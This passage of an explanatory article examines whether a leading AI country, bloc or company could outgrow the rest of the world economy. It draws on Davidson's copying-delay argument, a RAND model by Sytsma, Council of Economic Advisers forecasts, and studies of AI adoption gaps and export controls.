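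Some critics reply that copying may almost stop once AI does the research inside data centres. Few people would know secrets to leak, and no human spy could join a research team of AI systems. If research ran at 100 times its usual speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the usual rate. If human engineers needed six months to work out how to make a new product, it would be long out of date by the time they finished. But followers with good AI of their own could also copy faster, and they could study the leader's products for clues.

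The disagreement comes down to two numbers. If a follower is on the same growth path as the leader but *L* years behind, and the leader's output has grown at an average rate *g* over those years, the leader is

e^(*gL*)

times as large. For the leader to hold 90 per cent of their combined output, *gL* must be about 2.2. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, that requires a delay of 73 years. If output doubled every month, a delay of a little over three months would be enough, about as long as the recent delay between the best AI models and the best open-weight ones. The leader therefore dominates only if the time needed for copying shrinks more slowly than growth speeds up.

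### Whether a majority would stay together

A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original bloc.

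But foresight might not protect all 100. Suppose nobody joins a bloc that will later exclude them. Two equal partners are safe because neither has a majority, but in a group of three, two could exclude the third. A group of four is safe because it would take three members to exclude the fourth, and one of those three would be excluded next. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe. Sixty-four people could therefore outgrow the other 36 without fearing a further split.

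Davidson gives other reasons the precedent might not deter a bloc. Its members might share an ideology, use AI to make binding promises, or accept the risk. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

### Space and single companies

A country could also gain by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than the world economy uses. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, their shares would stay the same, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country with 90 per cent of world output when expansion began would keep 90 per cent of the new resources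 even if others later matched its technology.

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps gained by automating its research first. Before that monopoly ended, it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

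Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later added that AI might improve very rapidly before this stage, which would make monthly doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to intervene. But a company is better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse sales that helped its rivals.

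### What chance would change

Davidson's growth curves contain no randomness. The table adds randomness to the case where the leader has stopped trading with the rest of the world, and shows how much bad luck would let the other bloc outgrow the leader.

| Leader's share of output at the start | Chance that yearly shocks reverse the outcome | Sudden loss of output that would reverse it | Delay that would reverse it |
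|---|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent | 41% | 4% | 5 months |
| 55 per cent | 13% | 18% | 27 months |
| 60 per cent | 1% | 33% | 5 years |
| 70 per cent | nearly 0 | 57% | 13 years |

*The leader at first grows by 10 per cent a year, and growth rates are proportional to output. Yearly shocks are independent, with a volatility of 6.5 per cent, the long-run figure estimated earlier for countries. During a delay, the leader's output stands still while the other bloc grows. The chances are approximate.*

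Ordinary economic shocks hardly matter for a leader with 60 or 70 per cent of world output, but they make the outcome almost a coin toss for one with close to half. A bare majority is therefore not enough for a confident forecast.

Faster growth makes yearly shocks less important, because they have less time to add up. If the leader starts with 55 per cent and at first grows by 30 per cent a year instead of 10, the chance that yearly shocks reverse the outcome falls from 13 to about 2 per cent. But the longest delay it can have without losing also falls, from 27 months to 9, so luck in timing matters more.

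Luck could affect even a large country with millions of workers and firms, because the start of fast growth might depend on a few research teams, much as the strongest yeast mutations depended on a few lucky cells. Suppose each bloc's starting date is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one year. A leader with 60 per cent of output then has about a 12 per cent chance of losing if its growth starts at 30 per cent a year, and almost no chance if it starts at 10 per cent.

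A war or political collapse acts as a large proportional shock. The former Soviet territory suffered a relative decline of about two-thirds between 1973 and 1998. A sudden loss of that size would erase even a 70 per cent lead.

A leaked technology changes growth rates permanently. Suppose the United States has 25 per cent of world output, and its AI lets it grow four times as fast as another economy of the same size would. It then outgrows the rest of the world combined, because four times 25 is more than 75. If a leak cuts its advantage from four times to two, the rest of the world grows faster, because two times 25 is less than 75. But if the leak comes after the United States has passed one-third of world output, the United States still grows faster, because twice its share is more than the rest of the world's share.

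### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI would last. In the model, a leading bloc competes with a follower. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot catch up through its own investment or policy.

The model follows the gaps between the blocs in technology, in how widely they use AI and in computing hardware. All are on the log scale. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the technology gap *X* and the gap in use *Z* change according to

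d*X*/d*t* = *aX* + *bZ*

d*Z*/d*t* = *cX* − *mZ*.

- *a* is the effect of the technology gap on itself. It is negative if copying shrinks the gap and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it.
- *b* measures how much a bloc improves its technology by using AI more widely.
- *c* measures how much better technology increases the use of AI.
- *m* is the rate at which the gap in use would close on its own.

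If *a* is positive, the gaps always widen. They can also widen when *a* is negative, if *bc* is greater than *m* times the size of *a*. For example, suppose both gaps would shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own and *b* and *c* are both 0.3. Then *bc* is 0.09, which is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the gaps eventually grow by 10 per cent a year. When hardware is scarce, income can create a similar loop, because a richer bloc buys more chips, which let it use AI more widely and learn more from doing so.

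Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew most of the model's parameters at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leading bloc's income per person became at least 100 times the follower's. If the blocs had equal populations, the leader would then produce at least 99 per cent of their combined output. The gap was closing in about 21 per cent of simulations and widening more slowly in the remaining 28 per cent. Longer head starts made gaps of a hundredfold or more more common. When investment responded quickly, they appeared in 46 per cent of simulations with a three-month head start and in 62 per cent with a two-year one.

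These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which means about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that a technology lead widens itself. Roughly 78 per cent of those simulations reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others, and they produced 96 per cent of all such gaps. In the simulations where the gaps widened slowly, the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years, which few people would call decisive.

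The upper limit for *a* is also based on guesswork. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves by about 1.4 log units a year and that automated research might make this four times as fast. He assumes that half of the improvement matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy it. This gives 3 × 1.4 × ½ × ¼, or about 0.5. But this is how much the log gap would widen each year, whereas *a* multiplies the existing gap. With *a* at only 0.25, a log gap of 0.5 grows to about 74 in 20 years, which is a ratio of about 10³². Sytsma notes that the gap would stay finite if copying became easier as the gap widened. The simulations are therefore a better guide to whether a gap widens than to how large it becomes.

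The model also treats innovation as free of chance. If *a* is positive and the log gap in technology also changes randomly each year with standard deviation *s*, the chance that the first leader stays ahead in the long run is

Φ(*X*₀√(2*a*)/*s*),

where *X*₀ is the initial gap. This leaves out the effects of use and hardware. Suppose *X*₀ is 0.25, the result of a six-month head start in Sytsma's examples, and *s* is 0.2. The first leader then loses about 29 per cent of the time if *a* is 0.1 and 13 per cent if it is 0.4. Stronger feedback makes the first leader safer because it leaves less time for luck to reverse the order. If the first leader does lose its lead, the same feedback works for its rival.

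Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader had become five times as rich. The stronger, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and slows its research and investment. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 6 per cent of the simulations where the technology lead reinforced itself and in 67 per cent of the others, a figure based on only about 80 simulations. The other policy, limiting the leader's access to foreign markets, prevented far fewer such gaps. Acting before the gap reached five times generally worked better, and Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength.

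### Smaller forecasts and slower adoption

Most economic forecasts for AI are far below what Davidson's argument requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could make countries' economies diverge as the industrial revolution did. It collects estimates of how much AI will raise output, mostly over about ten years. They range from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent, and Goldman Sachs's is 7 per cent.

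If AI raised American output by 45 per cent and no other country's, the American share of world output would rise only from 25 to 33 per cent. A 7 per cent gain would raise it to 26 per cent. One study in the Council's list, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world in which AI does every human task and output grows by 45 per cent a year. If only the United States grew that fast and other countries grew by 3.4 per cent a year, its share would pass one half after about three years and 90 per cent after about ten. The Council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its figures neither support nor refute Davidson's argument.

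The size of the American lead depends on the measure. Private investment in AI in 2024 was 109 billion dollars in the United States and 9 billion in China, but the Council of Economic Advisers also cites an estimate of 56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The gap in capability was smaller. The Council cites a Microsoft report in which the best models from Israel, the last of seven leading countries, were 11 months behind the best American ones. The United States accounted for only 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT.

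Poorer countries could fall behind without any state trying to dominate them. A 2026 model published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving assumes that they adopt AI some years after the leaders. Like cyclists 30 seconds behind a leader who reaches a downhill stretch, they fall further behind even though the delay stays the same. In the central scenario, average incomes in developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Each year cut from the delay is worth about 42.6 trillion dollars, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

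Under the formula for copying delays, incomes fall to a fifth when *gL* is 1.6, for example if a country is ten years behind leaders growing by 16 per cent a year. If the leaders' growth later slows and the delay stays the same, the gap narrows again. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, likewise find that AI could cause a temporary but possibly long divergence. In their model, emerging economies adopt AI later and at first also face a rising cost of capital.

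AI adoption already differs widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives rates of over 50 per cent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 10 per cent in many lower-income economies. But *The Delegation Divide* (2026) found no evidence that middle-income countries use AI less than their mix of jobs would allow. Across 101 countries, use of Anthropic's models closely followed the amount of work AI could do (correlation 0.86). Anthropic's models also judged which work AI could do, which may have inflated the correlation.

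If jobs and skills explain much of the gap, access to AI alone will not close it. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends investing in people's ability to learn and use new technology, and making AI cheaper to adopt and more widely available.

### Export controls, sharing and concentrated power

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A China-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead in AI.

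He does not recommend this. Excluding other democracies would make Americans poorer too, and would conflict with values many of them hold. A small group that had seized power in a coup might have fewer scruples. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could also block sales that private companies would otherwise make. Concentrated power within a country could therefore make it easier for that country to dominate others.

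The Council of Economic Advisers also speaks of American "dominance", but it favours almost the opposite policy. It wants to achieve dominance partly by exporting American technology, and it welcomes a European commitment to buy 40 billion dollars' worth of American AI chips. By Davidson's reasoning, such sales make the United States richer but help other countries keep up. The Council also uses "dominance" in a different sense. It mainly compares countries' investment, performance and adoption, and a country can lead on all three with far less than half of world output.

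Sytsma declines to recommend a policy to any country. His simulations are also of little use for judging existing American chip controls, because they test restrictions that a follower imposes on a leader, while the United States is a leader restricting a follower. In the copying formula, controls like these lengthen the delay *L*. An extra year of delay reduces the follower's size relative to the leader by about 3 per cent when the leader's output grows by 3 per cent a year, and by half when the leader's output doubles every year.

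Those who expect copying to stop once AI does the research think a leader might need few or no controls. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Sytsma cites, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could emerge even if technology advanced gradually. On this view, a government that wanted to prevent dominance would have to share technology deliberately, because it could not rely on leaks and imitation to spread it.
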